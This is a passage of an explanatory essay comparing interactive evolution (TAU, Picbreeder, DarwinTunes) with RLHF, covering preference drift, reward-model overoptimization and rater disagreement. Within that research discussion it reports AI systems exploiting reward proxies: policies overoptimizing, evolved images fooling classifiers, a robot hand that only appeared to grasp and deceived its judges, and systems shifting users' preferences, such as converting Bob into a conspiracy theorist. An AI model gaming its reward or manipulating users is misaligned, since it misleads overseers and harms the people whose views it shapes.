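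They tried two ways of learning from the graph. In the first, a comparator takes the features of two designs and predicts which is better. In the second, the program turns the graph into scores. It puts every unbeaten design into the top layer, removes those designs, and fills the next layer the same way until none are left. Each layer gets a score, and the networks learn to predict the scores.

Hornby and Bongard tested both versions against plain interactive evolution on drawings made of connected lines. A program simulated a user whose target was a square. It scored each drawing on whether the ends met, the sides were equal and the corners were right angles, then selected the best drawing on the screen and up to two others within 10% of it. When a screen brought no improvement, the program requested another, and after repeated failures it went back a step. The table gives the share of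 250 runs that reached each level of squareness on the 15-design grid, with the average number of selection rounds in brackets.

| Level reached | Plain interactive evolution | TAU, score predictor | TAU, comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% (32) | 88% (31) | 97% (16) |
| 95% | 44% (63) | 70% (43) | 96% (23) |
| 99% | 3% (69) | 46% (46) | 84% (25) |
| 100% | 1% (74) | 33% (42) | 76% (22) |

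Hornby and Bongard report that TAU found near-optimal designs up to 2.7 times as fast and 15 times as reliably. The reliability figure understates the gain from the comparator, which reached the 99% level about 30 times as often as plain evolution. The speed averages appear to cover only the runs that reached a given level, and only seven of the 250 plain runs reached 99%, so the fairest speed comparison is at 80%, which most runs reached. At that level, the comparator halved the number of rounds from 32 to 16, which is within the 10 to 20 generations that Takagi gave as the usual limit of a person's patience. The score predictor saved almost no rounds at 80% and failed slightly more often than plain evolution.

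The comparator probably did better because the layers add information that the user never gave. Two designs in the same layer get the same score even if nobody compared them, and the programmers chose the gaps between layers. Christiano and colleagues similarly found that, with simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on the true scores. They attributed this to the widely varying scale of the rewards. On Atari games, neither kind of training was consistently better.

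This is no argument against scores as such, because an RLHF reward model learns its scores from comparisons.

A simulated user made hundreds of runs possible, but it also made the problem easier. It never tired or contradicted itself, and its target shape stayed the same throughout each run (a square in one set of runs, a triangle in another). Its preferences came from a single score, so the assumption of transitivity always held. Hornby and Bongard also gave the networks the relative lengths of the lines and the angles between them, and the simulated user's judgments were based mostly on these features. Nobody knows the corresponding features for a person choosing an attractive picture. The experiment is good evidence that a user model can save rounds when the target is fixed and the features are right, but it provides little evidence about real or changing taste.

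### TAU and RLHF, step by step

The RLHF system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 has nearly the same loop as TAU. They do not cite TAU, so the two systems are probably similar because both had to get thousands of evaluations from a few human judgments.

| Step | TAU | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Breeds designs against the user model for 25 generations, then waits | Trains a policy on predicted rewards while people go on judging |
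| Show | Up to 15 designs that the user model favours | Pairs of clips on which the reward models disagree most |
| Judge | The user selects the best designs | A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says they can't be compared |
| Store | All preferences, in a graph | All usable comparisons, in a database |
| Learn | Three networks predict the winner or a score | Three networks predict rewards that explain the comparisons |
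| Repeat | Until the user is satisfied | Throughout training, with questions coming less and less often |

TAU shows users the designs it predicts they will like, so each screen offers possible results as well as collecting feedback. Christiano and colleagues instead drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the ones on which their three networks disagreed most. They meant this to make each answer more informative, but in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. An artist might not tolerate a screen full of pictures chosen because the program can't predict how the artist will respond.

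TAU uses learned selection within each round, but the user makes the final choice after looking at the design. RLHF instead produces a policy, which goes on to generate outputs that no judge has seen.

TAU has to learn each user's preferences from scratch. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, pointed out that a session of 10 or 20 generations may end before a model has learned enough, and proposed using models of earlier users in the meantime. On each screen, their system compares the user's ratings with those predicted by the earlier models, picks the closest match and uses its predictions to breed candidates until the system has learned the current user's own preferences.

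In simulations, borrowing from other users sped up the search when the users were alike. To measure how alike real people are, Henmi and colleagues had groups of 10 or 11 people rate 15 designs on a five-point scale. Two people's ratings typically differed by 1.1 points for the design of a tiny machine, which required expert knowledge, by 1.5 for lighting meant to convey a certain impression, and by 1.8 to 1.9 for logos, which were a matter of taste. Only the differences for the machine and the lighting were within the range where borrowing helped in the simulations. RLHF usually borrows too, because it uses a model of paid labelers to represent users who never compared anything. These figures suggest that borrowing should work best for questions that require expert knowledge and worst for matters of taste.

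### When the user changes their mind

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* predicts that users will change their selection criteria as evolution proceeds, as does the piece on Tom Ray's website. The paper does not measure this, but it is easy to believe because the Skull's ancestors include a doughnut, and few people would choose a doughnut and a skull by the same criteria.

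Suppose that every screen offers a face and a car, and that a user picks the face ten times before deciding to breed a car. Under direct selection, the user's first car pick fills the next screen with altered cars. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the picks instead predicts that the user will choose a car as often as cars have won so far. After five car picks, it still gives cars a one-in-three chance. It rates a car as the more likely choice only after eleven car picks, when the user has gone through 21 screens in total.

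Developers can make the model give older picks less weight. If each pick counts for 80% as much as the one after it, cars pull ahead after three picks. But the model then never has more than five picks' worth of evidence, however long the user works. Discounting older picks can hurt if the target hasn't changed. Soderlund and Blair, in *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning*, evolved pictures to fool a network that was learning to tell them from real images. Networks trained on the pictures from all earlier rounds were better at telling the two apart than networks trained on only the last ten rounds.

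TAU has a more basic problem when the user changes their mind. If the user prefers A to B on one screen and B to A on a later one, the graph contains a loop. Neither design can enter a layer because each beats the other, so the scoring procedure never finishes. The comparator is less affected, since contradictory examples mostly lower a network's confidence. This would be easy to test by having the simulated user switch from a square to a triangle halfway through.

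The best measurements of how far people's choices drift come from a very different subject, kidney allocation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on how hard the comparison was.

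Keswani and colleagues then trained a separate model on each person's answers. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both the least stable, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. The error rate of this group's models also generally grew with the number of questions since training, and the increase was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. So stored models of some people become less accurate within days, even when no AI system is used to change their minds. The effect was smaller for most of the others.

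It is harder to say which changes a model should follow. The more stable participants came to rely more heavily on the features that mattered most to them, which may be because they had worked out what they believed or because they got tired and took a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. A system with a stored model has to guess when it decides how much weight to give old answers. Direct selection avoids this guess, but it treats choices people make when tired the same as choices they have considered.

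A program can also save the user work without predicting their taste. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* introduces a system in which the user picks a promising candidate and can then ask for a short automatic search for descendants that behave differently from it and from one another. The program learns nothing about the user, so it has no model that could become outdated. On mazes designed to mislead a search for the exit, this method found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone, and eight to ten times faster by the clock, even including the person's time. The method needs a way to measure how much behaviors differ, and for the mazes it compared where the robot ended up. Finding an equally good measure for pictures or melodies would be harder.

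### When the system changes the user's mind

Retraining deals with preferences that change by themselves, but it may not be enough if the system helps to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem, to cover this case. The usual version has states, actions, rules for moving between states and one reward function, R. The paper adds a changing cognitive state for the person, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can alter θ.

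It then matters which version of the person does the scoring. Over H steps, three possible totals are:

- initial reward: R(θ at the start), added up over all steps
- real-time reward: R(θ at each step), added up over all steps
- final reward: R(θ at the end), added up over all steps

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates this content at −100 at first, but at +100 once it has changed him. Under real-time reward, showing it at every one of H steps gives a total of −100 + 100 × (H − 1), which is positive from the third step on. Under final reward, the total is positive from the first step, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. Initial reward protects Bob if the system learned his preferences before he changed. If it learned them afterwards, the best policy is to keep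 him a conspiracy theorist. Retraining may not change this, since Bob will again say that this is what he wants. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Carroll and colleagues match these totals to real systems, with some simplification. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the real-time case. Standard RLHF for language models resembles the final one, because labelers judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. They compare eight objectives and find fault with each. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only such policy is doing nothing.

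Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences people if their preferences develop differently from how they would have if it had taken no action. By that standard, an interactive evolution program influences its users all the time, as in the switch from a face to a car. But it has an incentive to influence them only if it has an objective that it can serve better by changing them. Plain interactive evolution has no such incentive, because its mutations are random and it doesn't plan beyond the next screen. TAU doesn't have one either, since it scores each design separately against a fixed snapshot of the user. A developer would create the incentive by training the program to maximize a user's approval over a whole session.

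Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove every danger. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets the next click but reduces trust later. A system that plans one step ahead will choose it every time, while one that plans further can learn to avoid it. A user who always clicks on the most striking picture could steer a breeding program in much the same way.

Two papers from July 2026 extend this argument. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system, so the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to follow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from one user to whole populations and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions and differences between people.

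Forming new preferences along the way is much of the reason to breed pictures, so it makes sense to follow the user's latest click. Following the latest request is less comfortable in Carroll and colleagues' opening example. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Under direct selection, the assistant would place the order, because it would always follow her current preference.

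## Does reward-model overoptimization occur when people select directly?

If a person picks every parent, reward-model overoptimization cannot occur because there is no reward model to exploit. Overoptimization, in which the reward model's score rises while the outputs get worse, is one of the best-measured faults of RLHF. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. People may still misdirect a search in a similar way.

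Published accounts of Picbreeder describe nothing like reward-model overoptimization. This is probably because a live selector does something differently, since a rough calculation suggests that clicking on pictures is not too weak a force to cause overoptimization, even compared with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

To observe overoptimization, researchers have to measure real quality throughout training, and human judges are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results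 with the gold model.

The policy was optimized against the proxy reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy so that its answers score higher on the proxy. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

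Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. They found a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The researchers fitted the constants a and b to the results. Roughly, a determines how fast the reward rises, and b determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. This b is unrelated to the penalty weight in the RLHF formula.

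Each method's reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the reward peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. If both methods peaked at 4 nats, best-of-n would lose its whole gain by 16 nats and reinforcement learning by about 30.

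Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve still fitted. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted well further out.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it did not exploit the proxy any faster.

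In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with and without a KL penalty had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence. The penalty only made training converge sooner, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Why the reward falls

The simplest form of Goodhart's law, called regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and both the reward and the error follow a bell curve. An output chosen for its high score will then tend to have a high error as well. If the errors vary as much as the true rewards, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the score. The score therefore overstates the improvement, but selecting for higher scores still raises the true reward on average.

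The reward can fall only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the search moves away from familiar outputs. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to reward length, and keeps doing so even when answers become too long. They think this effect, called extremal Goodhart, explains most of the downturn in their curves. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, because their 2022 models weren't capable of it. They advise against extrapolating their curves to systems that could do this.

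### Removing the reward model isn't enough

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model, so it can show whether such a model causes overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings of the KL penalty. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each model's summaries were better than those written by people.

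With all three methods, win rates rose as the developers let the policy move further from its starting point, then fell. Runs with the loosest limits on this movement often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Win rates fell most for the smallest model, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

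Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO only trains the policy to make A and B equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the probability meets that requirement, but so does one that gives almost all the probability to C, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest equally between A and B. Real data leave far more answers unjudged. In a toy problem with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved probability onto sequences that weren't in the data.

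Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. It arises when optimization continues on a fixed set of judgments and reaches outputs that those judgments don't cover. GPT-4 is only a stand-in for human readers, but it wasn't used in training, so the falling win rates under its judgments are reasonable evidence that the summaries got worse.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

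In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much optimization a given set of comparisons can support. Their theory treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Comparing M pairs gives information about at most 2M answers, and the expected reward of any other answer is still the average. The optimizer can therefore do no better than find the best of the compared answers. On average, the best of m draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m).

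The KL budget K, meaning how far the policy may move, imposes a limit of the same form. Whichever limit is lower decides the outcome:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Further optimization can't help once K passes the logarithm, so the sensible budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by just 37%.

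Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward rose in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Flipping about a third of the labels at random made the fit only slightly worse.

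These results rule out rapid growth more clearly than they establish the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and the two formulas were statistically distinguishable only for the larger proxies, most clearly when the labels had no noise. Aouad and colleagues also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so part of the gain may come from a wider range of prompts. The fits describe how high the reward gets, and the advice on setting the KL budget comes from the theory. Tests with human judges and with actual policy training remain to be done.

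The theory's main simplification is that each answer's reward is independent, so knowing that one answer is good doesn't help predict whether a similar one is. Real reward models generalize from one output to another. The simplification matters for breeding, since evolution works only because offspring resemble their parents.

### How hard does clicking on pictures push?

The same units can describe a Picbreeder session. The figures that follow are an original calculation from the site's settings, not a published measurement.

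Imagine a user who picks one of 15 random offspring, and compare the result with a blind pick. Rank every possible offspring by the user's taste, and let u be the share that a given offspring beats. Picking the best of n makes that offspring n·u^(n−1) times as likely as a blind pick would. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen offspring gives the formula that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n:

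KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 15 pictures, this is 2.71 − 0.93, or about 1.77 nats. That is the most that picking one picture from fifteen can move the distribution, and an undecided user moves it less.

For a whole lineage, the chain rule for KL divergence adds up the average contribution of each step. The comparison is now with a lineage of the same length in which every pick was blind. If the user picks a single parent in each generation, the limits are:

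| Selection | Largest possible KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|
| Best of 15, once | 1.8 |
| Best of 1,000, once | 5.9 |
| Best of 60,000, once | 10.0 |
| 20 generations, an average Picbreeder session | 35 |
| 74 generations, the ancestry of the Skull | 131 |
| 151 generations, the ancestry of an average published picture | 268 |

All of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results, including the downturns, lie within about 10 nats. One ordinary breeding session can move the distribution more than three times as far. Best-of-n would need about seven quadrillion pictures to move it 35 nats in a single selection, whereas the breeder looks at only 300, because each choice starts from the result of the last.

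Real sessions must fall short of these upper limits because selecting several parents at once weakens the selection, and many picks were probably between nearly equal candidates. Later mutations can also undo the gains from an earlier pick.

Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, because a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward. Similarly, a picture's background can change while the user attends only to the face in front. So a KL divergence of 35 nats doesn't mean that the session should have produced overoptimization.

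Even so, people would have to fall far short of the limit for their selection to be too weak. A user who achieved a third of the limit would pass 10 nats within one session, and 4% of the limit would be enough to pass it over 151 generations. Weak selection pressure may contribute, but it is a poor explanation by itself.

### The same encoding under a different selector

Evolution can overoptimize badly when a learned model does the selecting. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures with compositional pattern-producing networks, the encoding that Picbreeder uses. They replaced the human selector with a network trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. A picture was more likely to survive if the network was more confident that it belonged to some class. For each class, the MAP-Elites algorithm kept the picture that the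 network scored highest.

After 5,000 generations, the network's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 88%, similar to its confidence in real photographs. Its confidence in many of the evolved pictures was above 99.99%. Yet people couldn't recognize what the pictures were supposed to show. Nguyen and colleagues called them fooling images.

Picbreeder's users had bred recognizable pictures with the same encoding, so the encoding didn't cause the unrecognizable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues showed some of the users' pictures to the same network, its top label was often related to the title the breeder had given. Human selection had produced pictures that both people and the network could recognize, while selection by the network produced pictures that it scored highly but people couldn't recognize.

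The comparison isn't controlled. The network's pictures had to match assigned classes, while Picbreeder's users could breed a picture first and then decide what it looked like. The Picbreeder pictures were also examples of successful breeding.

A viewer who is told the class can often see which features the network responded to. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. These features reliably indicate the object in photographs, but the evolutionary search found pictures that have the features without the object, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. Many of the pictures repeat a feature, and the network's confidence usually fell a little when the researchers removed some of the copies.

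TAU trains three networks to predict its user's choices. Using several networks can reveal errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. Some fooling images fooled only the network they had evolved against, while others received over 99.99% confidence from two separately trained networks, even when the two had different designs.

### What a live selector does differently

A person who judges every screen supplies new information exactly where the search has got to. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests how much this might be worth. If developers replace the reward model k times at equal distances along the way, using fresh comparisons each time, the prediction for reinforcement learning becomes:

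R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak moves k times further out and becomes k times as high, so using two reward models in turn would double the largest possible gain. This assumes that a and b stay the same for every new model and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues say that the formula must fail when k is large enough, so it can't describe a system that gets a new judgment at every step. Fresh labels also don't remove regressional Goodhart, which depends on the noise in each new model.

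Nguyen and colleagues found a case in which retraining a network did not stop evolution from producing images that fooled it. They added a class for fooling images to a network that classified handwritten digits, retrained it and restarted evolution. The retrained network recognized the old fooling images, but evolution soon produced new ones, and this continued through many rounds.

These findings are compatible. In Gao and colleagues' formula, each new reward model is used for only a fraction of the total distance before another replaces it. In the digit experiment, the search ran in full against each new network, with no correction until it had succeeded. Fresh judgments should help most when they come often enough to keep the search from getting far between them, as in plain interactive evolution, where people judge every generation.

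Aouad and colleagues' formula helps illustrate why it is useful to ask the person again after the search has moved. Twenty picks from screens of 15 imply 280 pairwise results. For a fixed model trained on these results, the formula puts the useful KL budget at no more than about 6 nats. The same 20 picks, made one at a time on new pictures, can steer a lineage by up to 35 nats. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the theory assumes that all the pairs were chosen in advance.

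A person selecting directly can also stop when the results get worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, anyone watching the gold reward could have ended the run when that reward peaked, but the optimizer used only the proxy reward. A Picbreeder user sees each result before continuing and can press the back button if the last few generations were a mistake. Even if the whole branch turns out badly, the image the user started from is still in the archive for others to use.

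This protection can fail when quality declines slowly, because the user compares pictures on the same screen, which may all have become slightly worse together. The pictures that Bontrager's volunteers selected gradually developed flaws that had nothing to do with a reward model, which shows that quality can fall even when a person makes every choice.

Looking at each result also doesn't help if the fault can't be seen. Gao and colleagues point to a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The judges rewarded it because it looked to them like a real grasp. A person picking the best clips by hand would have made the same mistake, and evolution guided by those choices would have produced the same behavior.

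Changing goals are a harder explanation to assess because they can both reduce overoptimization and hide it. A user who spends five generations on each of four ideas applies at most about 9 nats of selection to each, although the whole session can reach 35, so there is less opportunity to exploit a flaw in the user's judgment. But if someone sets out to breed a face and publishes a car, there is no fixed standard for judging whether the car is worse than the earlier pictures.

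Picbreeder's ratings show no decline in long lineages, but they can't establish whether overoptimization occurs, because users would usually have left a lineage unpublished if it went wrong. To find out, researchers would need unpublished pictures from every stage of a lineage, rated by people who had not bred them.

### DarwinTunes and the test of lasting value

One music experiment, DarwinTunes, did collect ratings from every stage. *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes a website that played short loops of computer-generated sound to the public. The population consisted of 100 loops, which listeners rated on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". According to Inside Science, whenever listeners had rated 20 loops, the program bred from the ten highest-rated and dropped the other ten. Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 listeners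 gave 85,533 ratings.

Afterwards, the researchers had a separate group of listeners rate samples from the whole history, and did not use these ratings for breeding. The ratings are close to a human version of Gao and colleagues' gold reward. Appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations, then stayed roughly flat for the remaining 1,900 or so, without falling.

To find out why it stopped rising, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

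change in average = effect of selection + effect of transmission

Selection raises the loops' average score when better loops leave more offspring, but transmission lowers it when offspring are worse than their parents. If the parents are 0.3 points better than the average loop and their offspring are 0.3 points worse than the parents, the average stays the same, however good the listeners' judgment is. MacCallum and colleagues attributed most of the levelling off to this loss in transmission.

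The loops never reached the combination of clear chords and complex rhythms that the researchers estimated would be most appealing. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the researchers suspected that crossover was separating genes that worked well together, or that pleasing loops were especially vulnerable to mutation. Under either explanation, the limit came from how the program copied music rather than from what people chose.

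The absence of a fall in quality is only weak evidence against overoptimization. The loops stopped improving even by the ratings used for selection, so those ratings never rose far enough to test whether they would stop tracking quality.

Selection in each round was also fairly weak. Breeding from the best half of a batch can shift the distribution of parents by at most log 2 (0.69 nats), less than half the limit for one Picbreeder pick. The 50,480 loops received fewer than two ratings each on average, so survival must often have depended on luck.

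The limit grows with each round of breeding, though. The program made about 20 new loops per generation in a population of 100, so a typical line of descent went through a round every five generations, or around 120 rounds by generation 600. Counting one parent at each step, the limit is then about 83 nats. As with Picbreeder, nobody knows how close the real figure came to the limit.

The test ratings came from different people, but those people also judged short loops soon after hearing them. A loop that makes a strong first impression but becomes annoying after an hour would do well on both sets of ratings. Gao and colleagues describe the same limitation in their experiments, where they could measure the difference between the proxy and its labels, but not between the labels and what people really want.

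A person's pick is therefore a proxy too. Suppose a picture's immediate appeal is its lasting value plus an independent novelty effect that varies just as much. If lasting value has a standard deviation of 1, the most appealing of 15 pictures will on average be 2.5 above the mean in immediate appeal but only 1.2 above it in lasting value. That is still an improvement, but the results would get worse if the program could keep breeding for a quality that people enjoy in small amounts and tire of in large ones, such as loudness or bright colour. Neither fresh judgments nor a back button would prevent this, because people really would like each new version best at the time.

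Armand Leroi, one of the researchers behind DarwinTunes, told Scientific American that they had played the music at informal parties. He called it listenable and danceable, but said "you don't want to listen to them all night". Imperial College London's announcement, *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), invited people to download the loops as ringtones. The number of people who still had their ringtone a month later would be a better measure of lasting value than a rating on first hearing.

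## What happens when the people choosing disagree?

In RLHF, many people judge the answers, but developers usually train a single model. When the judges disagree, the standard method merges their choices into one score per answer, which favours some people over others by a rule that nobody deliberately picked. Interactive evolution had the same problem when websites let crowds vote on which pictures would breed. Picbreeder avoided this by letting each user copy a picture and breed it separately, which works for pictures but not for everything people ask of a language model.

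### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time. In newer datasets, the rate depends heavily on what people are judging. Agreement was nearly 80% on 300 sampled pairs in *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, and 78% in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information. The three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, averaged only 58% agreement, and one pair agreed 49% of the time, no better than chance.

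Raw percentages can also flatter the raters, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters also marked answers that left something out. They marked 16.5% of answers this way and agreed with each other on 76% of all answers. Two people marking that share at random would agree 72% of the time, so kappa is 0.12. Kappa for the raters' preferences is 0.61.

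Some of the disagreement arises because people's own choices are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 59% when their first preference had been slight. Two people with identical tastes who wavered this much would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it shows why an agreement rate alone can't distinguish a difference of opinion from inconsistency.

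Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree. They obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of answers to mostly real user requests. After they excluded pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so, raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples of disputed pairs that the researchers read, length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and raters split over which answer was better. Other disputes were about formatting, taste, or a request that could reasonably mean two things. Mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% of disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

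These categories are partly a matter of judgment. When three of the researchers labelled the same disputes, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Even so, the samples suggest that most disagreement isn't carelessness, although reward models are trained as if it were.

### From a 60/40 split to a one-sided policy

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Bradley–Terry fits a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(0.41/b), where b is the strength of the penalty. If the odds start out equal, A's share is:

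- 60% at b = 1
- 69% at b = 0.5
- 98% at b = 0.1

At b = 0.1, a preference held by two people in five almost disappears from the output, even though the reward model recorded it accurately. The preference can also be lost before the reward model is trained. Developers commonly reduce several votes on a pair to the majority choice, so A wins every time in the training data.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that without a penalty, the best policy gives only the majority's answer. A KL penalty of strength 1 reproduces the 60/40 split only if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. If the starting model gives A 90% of the time, training raises that to 93%. The paper proposes a different penalty, designed to make the policy's answers match the choice frequencies that the reward model predicts. It recommends this penalty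 only for questions without a single correct answer.

Real reward models often strongly favor one answer even when raters disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict raters' combined scores on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scale. On pairs where raters agreed, its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. Where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, its scores still differed by 1.34 points. Training on every individual vote made the models less decisive in general, but their scores still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

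*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found a related weakness. One Llama model's scores for answers correlated with human ratings at 0.43 over 500 examples, but at only 0.25 over the 60% on which raters disagreed most. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since an average rating means less when the raters are divided.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how a reward model merges votes. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the person is. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options.

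The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose that 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A:

- A beats B with 60% and C with 60%, for an average of 60%.
- B beats A with 40% and C with 100%, for an average of 70%.
- C beats A with 40% and B with 0%, for an average of 20%.

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won, so whoever chooses the answers to compare can change the result without changing anyone's opinion. The raters can change it too. If the 60 people who prefer A to B falsely say they like C better than B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

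Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the paper's main example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose leaving the grants out is worth 1 point to each of the 80% of users with high incomes, and including them is worth 10 points to each of the other 20%. Including them is then worth more on average, at 2 points per user compared with 0.8. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving them out, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

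Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, however many there are. Bradley–Terry recovers this order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but the grant example fails this condition because the information matters far more to one group. The researchers don't claim that weighing the intensity of preferences is always better, because doing so can give control to the people with the most extreme preferences.

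### Reward models that keep the disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to output a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer, so that the chance of A beating B becomes:

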